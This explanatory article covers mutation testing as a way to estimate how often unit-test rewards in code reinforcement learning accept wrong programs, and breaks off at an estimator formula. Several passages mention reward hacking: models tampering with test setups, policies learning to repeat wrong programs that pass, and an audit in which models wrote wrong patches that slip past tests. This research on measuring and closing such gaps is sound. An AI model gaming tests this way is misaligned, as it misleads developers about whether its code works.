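# Mutation score as an estimate of how often a unit-test reward accepts wrong programs

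## Unit tests as a training reward and mutants as test programs

A unit test runs a small piece of a program, usually a single function, on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers write unit tests to catch mistakes, and AI developers also use them to train language models to write code. The model writes a program, and the training algorithm rewards the model if every test passes. A suite of tests covers only some of the possible inputs, so some wrong programs also pass and earn the reward. The suite's false-acceptance rate is the probability that a program drawn from a stated distribution of wrong programs passes every test.

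Mutation testing offers one way to estimate how often a unit-test reward accepts wrong programs. A tester makes many copies of a correct program, each with a small deliberate change, and counts the copies that still pass the tests. The technique dates from the 1970s, and its inventors meant it to help programmers choose better test inputs.

### Training on pass or fail

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts with a reward function and making high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the model being trained (the policy) defines a probability distribution over programs for each task. The training algorithm samples several programs for a task and runs the same unit tests, called the reward suite, on each to determine its reward. It then adjusts the model to make the programs that passed more likely.

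Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, describe this as a standard recipe. The usual reward is binary, 1 if the program passes all the tests for its task and 0 otherwise. A common alternative pays the fraction of tests passed, which gives the model some signal on tasks where none of its programs passes everything. Li and colleagues compared the two on three base models and found no reliable gain from the fraction. With one 7-billion-parameter model the two rewards finished 0.3 percentage points apart in first-attempt success on held-out problems, and with a 4-billion-parameter model the binary reward finished ahead, 46.4% to 44.2%. (Success here again means passing all the unit tests, so these figures inherit whatever the tests miss.)

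Recent training reports use unit-test rewards for a range of tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, uses competitive-programming problems, some with assertions about a named function and others with pairs of input and expected output. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a harder setting, in which a 14-billion-parameter model tries to fix real bugs in real codebases through a command line, and the project's tests determine the reward at the end. The model can also earn the reward by tampering with the test setup, so the developers need to filter its commands. False acceptance is a separate problem, in which the tests run as intended but a wrong program passes them.

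Many of these systems use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO judges each program against the other programs sampled for the same task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a widely known reasoning model, gives a group size of sixteen. Each attempt in the group receives an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

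A positive advantage makes the program more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. If four of the sixteen programs pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is about +3.87, whether or not the program is correct. If all sixteen pass, or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes the update larger for questions whose answers vary little in correctness.

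### A small function and its tests

Here is a correct program for the task "return the largest number in a non-empty list of integers". Mutation testing for rewards uses such a program as the reference solution.

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The reward suite has three tests:

```python
assert largest([3, 1, 2]) == 3    # test A
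assert largest([2, 5, 4]) == 5    # test B
assert largest([7]) == 7          # test C
```

Now suppose the model submits a program whose body is `return max(xs[0], xs[-1])`, which compares only the first and last numbers. It gets A and C right, but on B it returns 4 instead of 5, so the suite rejects it and the reward is 0.

Another attempt has the body `return max(xs[:2])`, which takes the maximum of only the first two numbers. This is also wrong, because it returns 2 on `[1, 2, 9]`. But it passes all three tests, since the largest number in tests A and B is in one of the first two places and the list in test C has only one number. Its proxy reward, given for passing the suite, is 1, while its true reward, given only for correctness, is 0. If it is one of the four passing programs in the group of sixteen above, it gets the same +1.73 as the three correct ones.

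Developers noticed early that test suites with few tests make a poor reward. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) warned that some coding tasks have few tests and that pass/fail feedback on them "may be noisy and sub-optimal". Its developers got better results by training a separate neural network to score programs than by using the raw test outcome. Half a year later, *DeepSeek-R1* instead scored competition code by running predefined tests. It avoided neural scorers for reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, models tend to find ways to score well with them without doing the task well.

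"Noisy" is a slightly misleading word for the problem, because noise usually changes from one attempt to the next and tends to average out. The program that looks at two numbers passes tests A, B and C every time the model submits it. This is persistent false acceptance, and a policy that happens to write such a program can learn to repeat it.

### Mutation testing, step by step

The tester first picks mutation operators, which are rules for changing a program's text. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, lists about twenty for C, such as replacing one comparison with another, replacing one variable with another, and deleting a statement. Applying an operator at one place in the reference solution gives one mutant. The chapter advises against mutants that fail almost every test, since even a poor suite catches them.

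Next the tester runs the suite on the reference solution. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, include this check in the standard procedure. If the original program fails a test, the tester has to repair it before going on. The check can miss faults. While preparing the worked example for *Fault-Based Testing*, one of its authors discovered a fault in a program that he used regularly and believed to be correct. A test that should have exposed one of the mutants did not, because the original and the mutant gave the same wrong output. Comparing the two programs could not reveal the fault, though checking the output against a known right answer would have.

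Then the suite runs on every mutant. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails; otherwise the mutant survives. The table shows six mutants of `largest` and what each returns on the three tests. All six changes use operators on the textbook's list.

| Mutant | Change | Test A (expects 3) | Test B (expects 5) | Test C (expects 7) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x > best` becomes `x < best` | 1 | 2 | 7 | killed |
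| 2 | `x > best` becomes `x >= best` | 3 | 5 | 7 | survives |
| 3 | `best = xs[0]` becomes `best = 0` | 3 | 5 | 7 | survives |
| 4 | `best = xs[0]` becomes `best = xs[1]` | 3 | 5 | error | killed |
| 5 | the statement `best = x` disappears | 3 | 2 | 7 | killed |
| 6 | `return best` becomes `return x` | 2 | 4 | 7 | killed |

The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, here four out of six, or 67%.

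The two survivors are very different. Mutant 3 starts from zero instead of from the first number in the list. It still returns the right answer if the list contains a number that is zero or more, and all three tests use positive numbers. On `[-4, -9]` it returns 0, which is not in the list. The suite accepts this wrong program because it has no test where every number is negative.

Mutant 2 is correct. When `x` equals `best`, it replaces `best` with the same number, so the answer cannot change and no test can kill it. Testers call this an equivalent mutant, and it should not be counted as a wrong program. Excluding it raises the score from 67% to 80%, because the suite kills four of the remaining five mutants. In the textbook's example, which has four mutants, one killed and one equivalent, the same correction raises the score from 25% to 33%. Jia and Harman define the mutation score over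 non-equivalent mutants only, but no algorithm can identify all the equivalent ones, so a published score may or may not include the correction.

Nothing in the table is random, because a fixed suite either detects a given mutant or does not. Gopinath, Alipour and colleagues, in *How Hard Does Mutation Analysis Have to Be, Anyway?*, warn against giving each mutant its own probability of detection because some mutants are harder to catch than others. That would make sense if the tests were chosen at random. With a fixed suite, chance comes in only when the tester draws a sample from a larger set of mutants.

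### Two assumptions from the 1970s

According to Offutt and Untch's *Mutation 2000*, Richard Lipton proposed the idea in 1971 in a class term paper, "Fault Diagnosis of Computer Programs". Later work usually cites *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), which was written for working programmers.

A program can be wrong in endlessly many ways, and nobody can make a mutant for each, so these researchers relied on two assumptions.

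The first is the competent programmer hypothesis, which says that programmers write programs that are correct or nearly correct. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) state it more exactly: either the program does what its specification requires, or some program "close" to it does. If the hypothesis holds, a program that gives the right output on every test must be correct, provided that every close alternative either behaves identically to it or gives a wrong output on at least one test. The tests have then ruled out every close alternative that behaves differently.

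Even the close alternatives are too numerous to run, because a programmer may make several small mistakes at once. The second assumption, the coupling effect, is therefore that tests which catch all the simple errors in a program also catch most of the compound ones. Jia and Harman report a later, more precise version by Offutt, which defines a simple error as a single change to the program's text and a complex error as more than one. For example, combining mutants 1 and 3 gives a function that starts from zero and has its comparison reversed. It returns 0 on test A, so the suite rejects it. The assumption can fail when one error hides another. How often that happens has to be found by experiment, and the early experiments with small programs were encouraging.

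The competent programmer hypothesis was about people, and the argument by elimination started from a program that might be wrong. With a reward suite, the tester starts from a program assumed to be correct and uses its mutants to stand in for the wrong programs a model might write. The toy function shows how this substitution can fail. A fourth test, `largest([-4, -9]) == -4`, kills mutant 3 and raises the score, excluding the equivalent mutant, to five out of five. But the wrong program `return max(xs[:2])` also passes the new test, because −4 comes first in the list.

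The program is consistent with the competent programmer hypothesis, because it is one small edit away from `return max(xs)`, which is correct. But that is a different correct program from the one the tester mutated. The example doesn't refute the coupling effect either, because that effect assumes tests that catch all simple errors, and the six mutants don't come close to covering them all. An operator that stopped the loop after two numbers would have produced a mutant with the same behaviour, and its survival would have exposed the gap in the tests.

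A gap like this is tolerable for the purpose the inventors had in mind. A programmer treats the surviving mutants as a list of tests still to write and, as Offutt and Untch describe, keeps adding tests with the aim of bringing the score to 1. A score of 80% then only indicates how much work remains. Using that score to estimate that the suite accepts a fifth of wrong programs requires a much stronger assumption. *Fault-Based Testing* argues that a partial score is meaningful only to the extent that the mutants are a valid statistical model of how often actual faults occur. The chapter calls that assumption implausible and recommends aiming for 100% to avoid depending on it.

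## How surviving mutants estimate the false-acceptance rate

Error seeding, or "bebugging", means deliberately planting bugs in a program. Gerald Weinberg described it in 1970 as a way to train and motivate programmers, who would know that their program contained bugs they had not put there. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM turned it into a method for estimating how many unplanted bugs a program has. Estimating a false-acceptance rate from mutants relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness.

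### Error seeding

The tester plants S bugs in a program without telling the people who will test it. They find s of the planted bugs and also n real ones. If they find the same fraction of both, then

real bugs in total ≈ n × S ÷ s

Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, gives an example in which testing finds 219 real bugs and 73 of 100 planted ones. The estimated total is 219 × 100 ÷ 73 = 300 real bugs, so 81 remain. Testing missed 27% of the planted bugs, and the formula assumes that it missed 27% of the real ones too.

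Biologists count fish in the same way. In an example from *Fault-Based Testing*, a wildlife service tags 1,000 chub and puts them back in a lake. Fishermen later catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, which suggests that the lake holds about 6,000 untagged chub. The tagged chub can't be used to count the lake's trout unless trout are just as easy to catch. Likewise, planted bugs can't be used to count real bugs unless real bugs are just as easy to find. If Cameron's testers were only half as likely to find a real bug as a planted one, the 219 real bugs they found would be 36.5% of a total of 600, leaving 381 to find instead of 81.

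*Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) describes the usual remedy, which is to plant errors at random so that testers are equally likely to find planted and existing errors. But random placement doesn't guarantee that the two kinds are equally hard to find, because the tester still chooses what sort of errors to plant.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumption that planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. The experimenters took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured difficulty by how long a program ran, on average, before it failed. Planted and real errors both ranged from easy to very hard, which the experimenters took as support for the assumption. However, errors of the same type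 varied in difficulty, and a planted error occasionally corrected a real one.

Seeding worked less well outside that experiment. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reviews earlier work in which seeding gave good estimates of the easy errors left in a program but poor estimates of the hard ones, possibly because people tend to plant simple faults. This is a serious problem when judging a reward suite, because the wrong programs it accepts have errors hard enough to get past every test.

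Unlike seeding, mutation testing plants each error in a separate copy of the program, so one error can't hide or repair another. The reference solution is also assumed to be correct, so there are no real bugs in it to count. The result is therefore a proportion of wrong programs rather than a number of bugs.

### One suite, many rates

Let T be a test suite and D a distribution over programs, meaning a list of possible programs with a probability for each. The false-acceptance rate is

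F(T, D) = the probability that a program drawn from D passes T, given that it is wrong

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical analysis of training with unreliable rewards, defines the false-acceptance rate separately for each task and calls it the false-positive rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses the same definition.

The rate depends on D as well as T. In the `largest` example, the three tests accept one of the five wrong mutants, so F is 20% if each of the five is equally likely. Now suppose that three quarters of a model's wrong programs for this task return `max(xs[:2])`, which passes all three tests, and the rest return `max(xs[0], xs[-1])`, which fails test B. For that model, F is 75%. Adding the fourth test, which has only negative numbers, lowers the mutants' rate to zero and leaves the model's at 75%.

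The difference can be large in practice too. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects. A patch counted as wrong if it behaved differently from the project's own fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks, or 22.4%. With the same prompt, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. These are shares of tasks, not of wrong programs, so they are not values of F. The tests were the same each time, and Rajan concludes that such a rate depends on both the tests and the attacker. The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes a related result for a different kind of checker, one that judges answers without a reference. It rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% when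 a stronger model wrote them.

A false-acceptance rate should therefore always come with a description of the wrong programs used to measure it. For example, *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used programs that people had submitted to programming contests. The tests in CodeContests, a widely used training set, rejected 81.5% of the incorrect submissions on average and so accepted about 18.5%. The same tests may accept a language model's wrong programs at a different rate, because a model makes different mistakes than human contestants do.

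### The estimate from mutants

For mutants, D is usually the simplest distribution possible, in which every non-equivalent mutant has the same probability. The estimate is then

estimated F = surviving non-equivalent mutants ÷ all non-equivalent mutants

This is 1 minus the mutation score, provided that the score leaves out equivalent mutants.

Later sections use the following example. A tester draws 400 mutants at random from the much larger number that the operators can make from one task's reference solution. The suite kills 352 and 48 survive, so the mutation score is 88% and the raw survival rate is 12%. "Raw" means nobody has yet checked whether any survivors are equivalent to the reference solution.

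*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022), which compares tools that test programs with automatically generated inputs, treats the number of undetected mutants as an "ordinal measure" of the defects left after testing. This means that a suite with more surviving mutants leaves more defects than a suite with fewer, but the counts may not show accurately how many defects each suite leaves. A ranking is enough for some purposes, but a developer who wants to know how much reward goes to wrong programs needs an accurate estimate of the amount.

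The false-acceptance rate depends entirely on the hardest errors. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a study of faults in model-written code, defines a fault's difficulty as the share of tests that fail to reveal it. In the `largest` example, mutant 1 fails two of the three tests, so its difficulty is one third. Mutant 5 fails only test B, so its difficulty is two thirds. The suite accepts a wrong program only if its difficulty is 1. Two sets of wrong programs can therefore have the same average difficulty and very different false-acceptance rates. If every program in the first set fails half the tests, the average difficulty is one half and the suite accepts none of them. If half the programs in the second set fail every test and the other half fail none, the average is still one half, but the suite accepts 50% of them. The Pascal experiment's finding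 that planted and real errors are about equally hard on average is therefore not enough to justify the estimate.

A low false-acceptance rate also doesn't prove that a test suite is good, because tests that reject every program have a rate of zero. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the CodeContests tests against correct and incorrect submissions to each problem. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the incorrect submissions and at least 90% of the correct ones. Many of the test inputs broke the rules of their own problem, and others had several right answers but the tests accepted only one. Mutation testing rules out the worst cases by first requiring the reference solution to pass, but the tests may still reject a correct program written in another way.

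### The wrong share of passes

A developer looking at rewarded programs may want to know what fraction of them are wrong. This fraction, the wrong share of passes, differs from F, which is the fraction of wrong programs that pass.

Bayes' rule connects the two. Let c be the share of the model's programs for a task that are correct, and let a be the probability that a correct program passes. A fraction (1 − c) × F of all the model's programs are wrong and pass, and a fraction c × a are correct and pass. So

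wrong share of passes = (1 − c) × F ÷ [(1 − c) × F + c × a]

The denominator is the probability that a program earns the reward. Rad and colleagues derive the same expression for the expected reward and write it in terms of the share of bad programs.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 programs, assuming that 12% is the true false-acceptance rate for the model's own errors and that every correct program passes.

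| Share correct (c) | Correct programs, all passing | Wrong programs | Wrong programs that pass | Wrong share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 108 | 51.9% |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 60 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 900 | 100 | 12 | 1.3% |

The suite is equally strict in all three rows, but the share of rewarded programs that are wrong falls from more than half on a task the model rarely solves to almost none on a task it nearly always solves. A drop in this share during training may therefore mean only that the model has improved, while the tests still accept wrong programs at the same rate.

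If the tests reject some correct programs, wrong programs make up a larger share of those that pass. In Cai and colleagues' data, the original CodeContests tests accept 85.2% of correct submissions on average. If a single task had the average acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs, and half its programs were correct, 17.8% of the passing programs would be wrong, compared with 15.6% if all the correct programs passed.

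Some datasets give the wrong share, meaning the fraction of accepted patches that are wrong, but not F. Rajan examined patches from the training data of an open coding model. The model's developers had kept only patches that passed the tests. Of 873 accepted patches whose text differed from the reference fix, a language model reviewing the evidence judged 6.9% to be wrong. We can't calculate F from this set because it excludes the wrong patches that the tests rejected.

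The two quantities are easy to confuse because people call both the "false-positive rate". *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which generates tests for training, avoids this by reporting precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, so the wrong share of passes is 1 minus precision. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version with about a hundred. Zhang defines a task's "leakiness" as the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. If failing the extra tests means a program is wrong, leakiness is the wrong share of passes. Zhang also gives a pooled "FP rate" of 15.30% for the original tests. Gupta and Joshi repeat this number as the share of programs failing the extended tests that pass the original ones, which would make it a false-acceptance rate. Given how Zhang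 defines leakiness, it is more likely to be the wrong share of passes.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, reports that additional tests and filtering cut the dataset's "false positive rate" from 62% to 4%. The 4% is not comparable to the 18.5% that Cai and colleagues measured for the same dataset. The AlphaCode paper mentions that drawing fewer programs from the model tends to lower its figure, so that figure can't be F, which depends only on the suite and the distribution.

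### Rates for one task and for many

A mutation score covers only one task, since the mutants all come from one reference solution. A training set has thousands of tasks, and there are two common ways to combine their rates. One is to average F over the tasks. The other is to pool the wrong programs from all the tasks and calculate the share that passes, which gives more weight to tasks with more wrong programs.

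Suppose a model writes 100 programs for each of two tasks. On the easy task, 90 are correct and the suite rejects all 10 wrong ones. On the hard task, 10 are correct and the suite accepts 36 of the 90 wrong ones, or 40%. The average of the two rates is 20%, but the pooled rate is 36 out of 100 wrong programs, or 36%. If every correct program passes, 136 programs pass in total, and 36 of them, or 26.5%, are wrong. Bayes' formula gives the same 26.5% with the pooled rate and half of all programs correct. With the average rate it gives 16.7%, which is too low because the average weights the two tasks equally, while most of the wrong programs are on the task with the weaker tests.

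A mutation score pooled across tasks mostly reflects the tasks with long solutions, whether or not the model finds them hard. According to *Fault-Based Testing*, the number of mutants can grow with the square of the program's size, so a solution twice as long may contribute four times as many. It is better to calculate a survival rate for each task and weight it by the number of wrong programs the model writes for that task.

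Pooled rates also don't show how unevenly false acceptance is spread across tasks. When Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, 143 of the 216 tasks in the analysis had no measurable leakiness. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the leaky tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. GRPO compares a program's reward only with the rewards of other programs for the same task, so strict tests on other tasks don't help when the model is working on a leaky one.

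Rajan instead measures the share of tasks with at least one accepted wrong patch, which grows with the number of attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found such patches for 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks in each run, but for 35 across all three runs. This share measures how many test suites a determined attacker can get to accept a wrong patch, but not how often a model would write such a patch by accident.

### Four differences between the estimate and the target

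The developer of a reward suite would like to know the false-acceptance rate for the programs that the model writes once it has trained on the suite. The tester has the raw survival rate of some mutants. Three other rates lie between them, which makes five in all:

- R, the raw survival rate among the sampled mutants (12% in the example);
- R_all, the raw survival rate among all the mutants that the operators can make;
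- F_mut, the false-acceptance rate for all those mutants, with each one correctly labelled as right or wrong;
- F_start, the false-acceptance rate for the wrong programs that the model writes before training;
- F_trained, the same rate after training.

The total error is the sum of the differences between neighbours on this list:

R − F_trained = (R − R_all) + (R_all − F_mut) + (F_mut − F_start) + (F_start − F_trained)

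The equation is always true because the three middle rates cancel. R − R_all is sampling error, which depends on which mutants the tester happens to draw. R_all − F_mut is labelling error, which arises mainly because raw survival counts equivalent mutants as wrong programs. F_mut − F_start reflects the difference between the mistakes that mutation operators introduce and those the model makes. F_start − F_trained is the effect of training, which changes the mix of wrong programs and can favour those that pass the tests.

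Running more mutants reduces only the sampling error. Running every possible mutant would eliminate it but leave the other three differences unchanged. The differences can also offset each other. If equivalent mutants raise the estimate by four points, and the remaining mutants lower it by four because they are easier to catch than the model's own errors, the estimate is right by accident, and the same method may be badly wrong on the next task.

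The effect of training is the hardest of the four to measure in advance. Rad and colleagues note that error rates may drift as the model changes, and Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published rates come from fixed collections of programs or answers.

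## Equivalent mutants and other labelling errors

An equivalent mutant, such as mutant 2 of `largest`, passes every test that the reference solution passes. It therefore always survives, which raises the raw survival rate above the false-acceptance rate.

### Correcting the survival rate

Suppose that a share s of all the mutants survive and a share e are equivalent. All the equivalent mutants are among the survivors, so the wrong mutants that survive make up a share s − e of the total. Wrong mutants of any kind, killed or not, make up 1 − e. Therefore

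false-acceptance rate = (s − e) ÷ (1 − e)

In the running example, 48 of 400 mutants survive, so s is 12%. The table shows how the estimate depends on e.

| Equivalent share (e) | Equivalent mutants | Wrong mutants | Wrong mutants that survive | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 400 | 48 | 12.0% |
| 2% | 8 | 392 | 40 | 10.2% |
| 7% | 28 | 372 | 20 | 5.4% |
| 11% | 44 | 356 | 4 | 1.1% |

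Later sections use the 7% row, with 20 survivors among 372 wrong mutants.

Each extra percentage point of e lowers the estimate by about one point. If 40% of the mutants survived, this would hardly matter, because raising e from 2% to 11% would lower the estimate from 38.8% to 32.6%. With only 12% surviving, the same change cuts the estimate by a factor of nine.

The correction therefore matters most for good test suites. Better tests kill more of the wrong mutants but none of the equivalent ones, so equivalent mutants make up a larger share of the survivors. *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program where 5% of the mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80% of all mutants, so a quarter of the survivors are equivalent. In the 7% row above, 28 of the 48 survivors (58%) are equivalent.

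The survival rate is also an upper limit on e, because every equivalent mutant survives. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024) studied Code Defenders, a game in which some players write mutants and others write tests to kill them. The tests killed 91.07% of 18,223 mutants, so at most 8.93% were equivalent.

### Why no algorithm finds them all

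Take any program `p` and put it inside a small function:

```python
def f():
    p()
    return 0
```

Suppose a function runs a program `p` and then returns 0, and a mutation operator changes the 0 to a 1. If `p` eventually stops, the two versions return different numbers. If `p` runs forever, neither version returns anything, so they are equivalent. An algorithm that could always recognise equivalent mutants could therefore tell whether any program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) treats mutant equivalence as one case of the wider undecidable problem of whether any input can achieve a given testing goal.

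The proof only rules out a method that works for every program, and many individual cases are easy. Kushigian and colleagues sorted 215 equivalent mutants by the reason no test could kill them. In 2% of them, the program could never reach the altered code. In 67%, the altered code ran but changed nothing, as in mutant 2 of `largest`. In the other 31%, it changed an internal value that never affected the output, such as the starting value of a variable that the program overwrites before reading.

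A tester can avoid many equivalent mutants by choosing cruder operators, but these also produce fewer errors that are hard to catch. Changing `a < b` to `a >= b` reverses every decision, so almost any test that runs the line will detect it. Changing it to `a != b` matters only when a is greater than b. In a loop that counts up to b one step at a time, a never exceeds b, so the mutant is equivalent. Elsewhere the same change can produce an error that is very hard to catch. Kushigian and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off. It is a problem here because the false-acceptance rate depends entirely on the errors that are hardest to catch.

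### How common they are

The published share of equivalent mutants varies too much for a tester to assume a standard value of e. Gopinath and colleagues found figures from 2% to 50% in the literature, depending heavily on the program. They also cite a compiler-based study in which, on average, 7% of mutants were equivalent and 20% were redundant. A redundant mutant may well be wrong, but it behaves like another mutant, so including both counts the same error more than once.

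The 7% in that study is a minimum, because it includes only the equivalent mutants that a compiler could recognise. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* reports that this technique finds 30% of equivalent mutants. At that rate, 7% detected would mean about 23% in total, which happens to match a separate hand analysis of 18 C programs. The 7% in the running example is therefore an assumption about one task, not a typical value.

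Kushigian and colleagues got a much lower figure for Java. They inspected 1,992 mutants from seven projects and found 215 equivalent ones, or 10.8%. But they had oversampled the mutants that could be equivalent, and after correcting for this they estimated shares of 1.84% to 5.24%, with a median of 2.97%. They attribute much of the difference from earlier work to the choice of operators. Their tool doesn't use the operator that adds 1 to a variable or subtracts 1 from it, which produced 94.8% of the equivalent mutants that the compiler found in one earlier study.

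Language models can produce a higher share of equivalent mutants than rule-based tools do. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Gulati and colleagues (2025) hand-checked 381 mutants generated by a language model and found that 36% were equivalent, compared with a typical 10% to 15% for rule-based tools.

### Checking survivors by hand

A tester has to check only the survivors, because a mutant that fails a valid test behaves differently from the reference solution. Kushigian and colleagues needed about five minutes per mutant, so the 48 survivors in the example would take four hours, and a thousand such tasks would take 4,000. Marsit, Omri and Mili argue in *Estimating the survival rate of mutants* that it is enough to estimate the number of equivalent mutants without identifying each one. One way to do this is to check a random sample of the survivors.

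People also mislabel mutants. In a 1980 study by Allen Acree, two software engineers classified surviving mutants of four COBOL programs. Kuznetsov, Gambi and colleagues (2024) report in *Empirical Evaluation of Frequency Based Statistical Models for Estimating Killable Mutants* that an average of 23% of the labels in that study were wrong, but Gopinath and colleagues cite the same study for error rates of up to 20%. In the game Code Defenders, nearly two thirds of the players could not identify equivalent mutants accurately.

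Kuznetsov and colleagues did better by training their labellers and having them justify each label. To call a mutant killable, a labeller had to give a test that would expose it, and to call it equivalent, a convincing explanation. Two people independently labelled 1,016 surviving mutants from ten Java projects and settled disagreements in a discussion with a third. Excluding the project used for training, fewer than 5% of the labels turned out to be wrong. However, only 42 of the survivors, or about 4%, turned out to be equivalent, so a single labeller could make about as many mistakes as there were equivalent mutants. The two labellers' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.48.

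In the running example, the estimate is 5.4% with correct labels. It rises to 7.1% if the labeller mistakes a quarter of the 28 equivalent mutants for wrong programs, and falls to 4.1% if the labeller mistakes a quarter of the 20 wrong programs for equivalent ones.

### Compilers and random inputs

An optimizing compiler simplifies a program while translating it. If the reference solution and a mutant compile to identical code, they are equivalent. This method almost never labels a wrong program as equivalent, but it misses many equivalent mutants. For example, Python's compiler produces different code for `>` and `>=`, so the method would not recognise mutant 2 as equivalent.

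Two versions of the method found only 3.3% and 5.1% of the equivalent mutants in Kushigian and colleagues' hand-labelled set, compared with the 30% reported elsewhere. Their own tool, which looks for ten common patterns, such as a changed loop condition that can't alter the number of repetitions, found 29%. A tool that finds 30% would remove only 8 of the 28 equivalent mutants in the example, leaving an estimate of 10.2%.

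Random inputs have the opposite weakness. The tester runs both programs on many random inputs, and a single valid input on which only the mutant gives a wrong answer proves that the mutant is wrong. If the outputs always agree, the mutant may still be wrong on inputs that never came up. When two functions differ on a fraction d of all inputs, the probability that n independent random inputs all miss the difference is

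(1 − d)ⁿ

Gopinath and colleagues calculate that 9,604 inputs are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that two functions differ on less than 1% of inputs. A more cautious version of their argument requires 50,000. Both numbers come from a formula for estimating any proportion to within one percentage point. If the outputs match on every input tested, then by the expression above, 299 inputs are enough for the same conclusion, and 9,604 inputs lower the limit from 1% to about 0.03%.

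Even a limit this small can hide an obvious bug. Mutant 3 of `largest`, which starts from zero, is wrong only when every number in the list is negative. If each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, that is true of one in eight random lists of three numbers, but only about one in a million lists of twenty. A tester who tried 9,604 lists of twenty numbers would have a 99% chance of seeing no difference between the mutant and the original. The choice of inputs therefore matters as much as their number, and Gopinath and colleagues' tool lets the tester supply a generator of suitable inputs. They note that for binary search, which requires a sorted list, agreement on 99% of sorted lists means something very different from agreement on 99% of all lists.

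The two methods work well together because a compiler can prove that a mutant is equivalent and random inputs can prove that one is wrong. Suppose the compiler proves 8 of the 48 survivors equivalent and random inputs prove 15 wrong, leaving 25 undecided. If all 25 are equivalent, the false-acceptance rate is 15 out of 367, or 4.1%. If all 25 are wrong, it is 40 out of 392, or 10.2%. Reporting this range is more honest than assuming a value of e.

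### Language models as judges

The mutants that Foster and colleagues checked came from ACH, a system that plants privacy bugs in the code of Meta's apps and writes tests to catch them. ACH also uses a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to judge whether a mutant always does the same thing as the original. If "unsure" answers count as "equivalent", 79% of the mutants the model labelled equivalent really were (a precision of 0.79), and it identified 47% of the equivalent mutants (a recall of 0.47).

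Simple pre-processing raised these figures to 0.95 and 0.96. Many of ACH's mutants were exact copies of the original, or differed only in a comment describing a bug that the code didn't contain. Deleting the added comments and comparing the text with the original catches all of these without a language model. Foster and colleagues attribute the high figures to the kind of mutants they had rather than the judge's ability. Ordinary mutation operators produce neither exact copies nor misleading comments, so neither pair of figures applies directly to their mutants.

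The judge wrongly called 17 of 222 non-equivalent mutants equivalent. As a rough guide, that error rate and a recall of 0.47 would change the running example's 5.4% to 8.6%. The judge might mislabel wrong survivors more often, because their errors are subtle enough to pass every test.

Meta's hand labels also define non-equivalent mutants too broadly for evaluating a unit-test reward. They include any mutant that changes the program's internal state, even if the output stays the same. This suited Meta because its engineers review the tests and never have to look at equivalent mutants. But the reward depends on output. Nearly a third of Kushigian and colleagues' equivalent mutants changed only internal state, and Meta's definition would count these as wrong programs.

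*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 language models with older methods on 4,390 pairs of programs in Java and C. The language models' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 75% higher than that of compiler-based methods on Java, but only 7% to 19% higher than that of simpler machine-learning classifiers. Models fine-tuned on labelled pairs did best, and prompting alone did worse. Both this study and Meta's used models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may detect equivalent mutants more accurately.

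### Estimating the number without labels

Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from the number they saw only once or twice. *Mutation Analysis* (2022), a paper on evaluating tools that test programs with generated inputs, called this a promising way to estimate equivalent mutants. Tests take the place of field surveys and killed mutants the place of observed species. The best-known formula, Chao's estimator, is

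killable mutants ≈ K + ((T − 1) ÷ T) × Q₁² ÷ (2 × Q₂)

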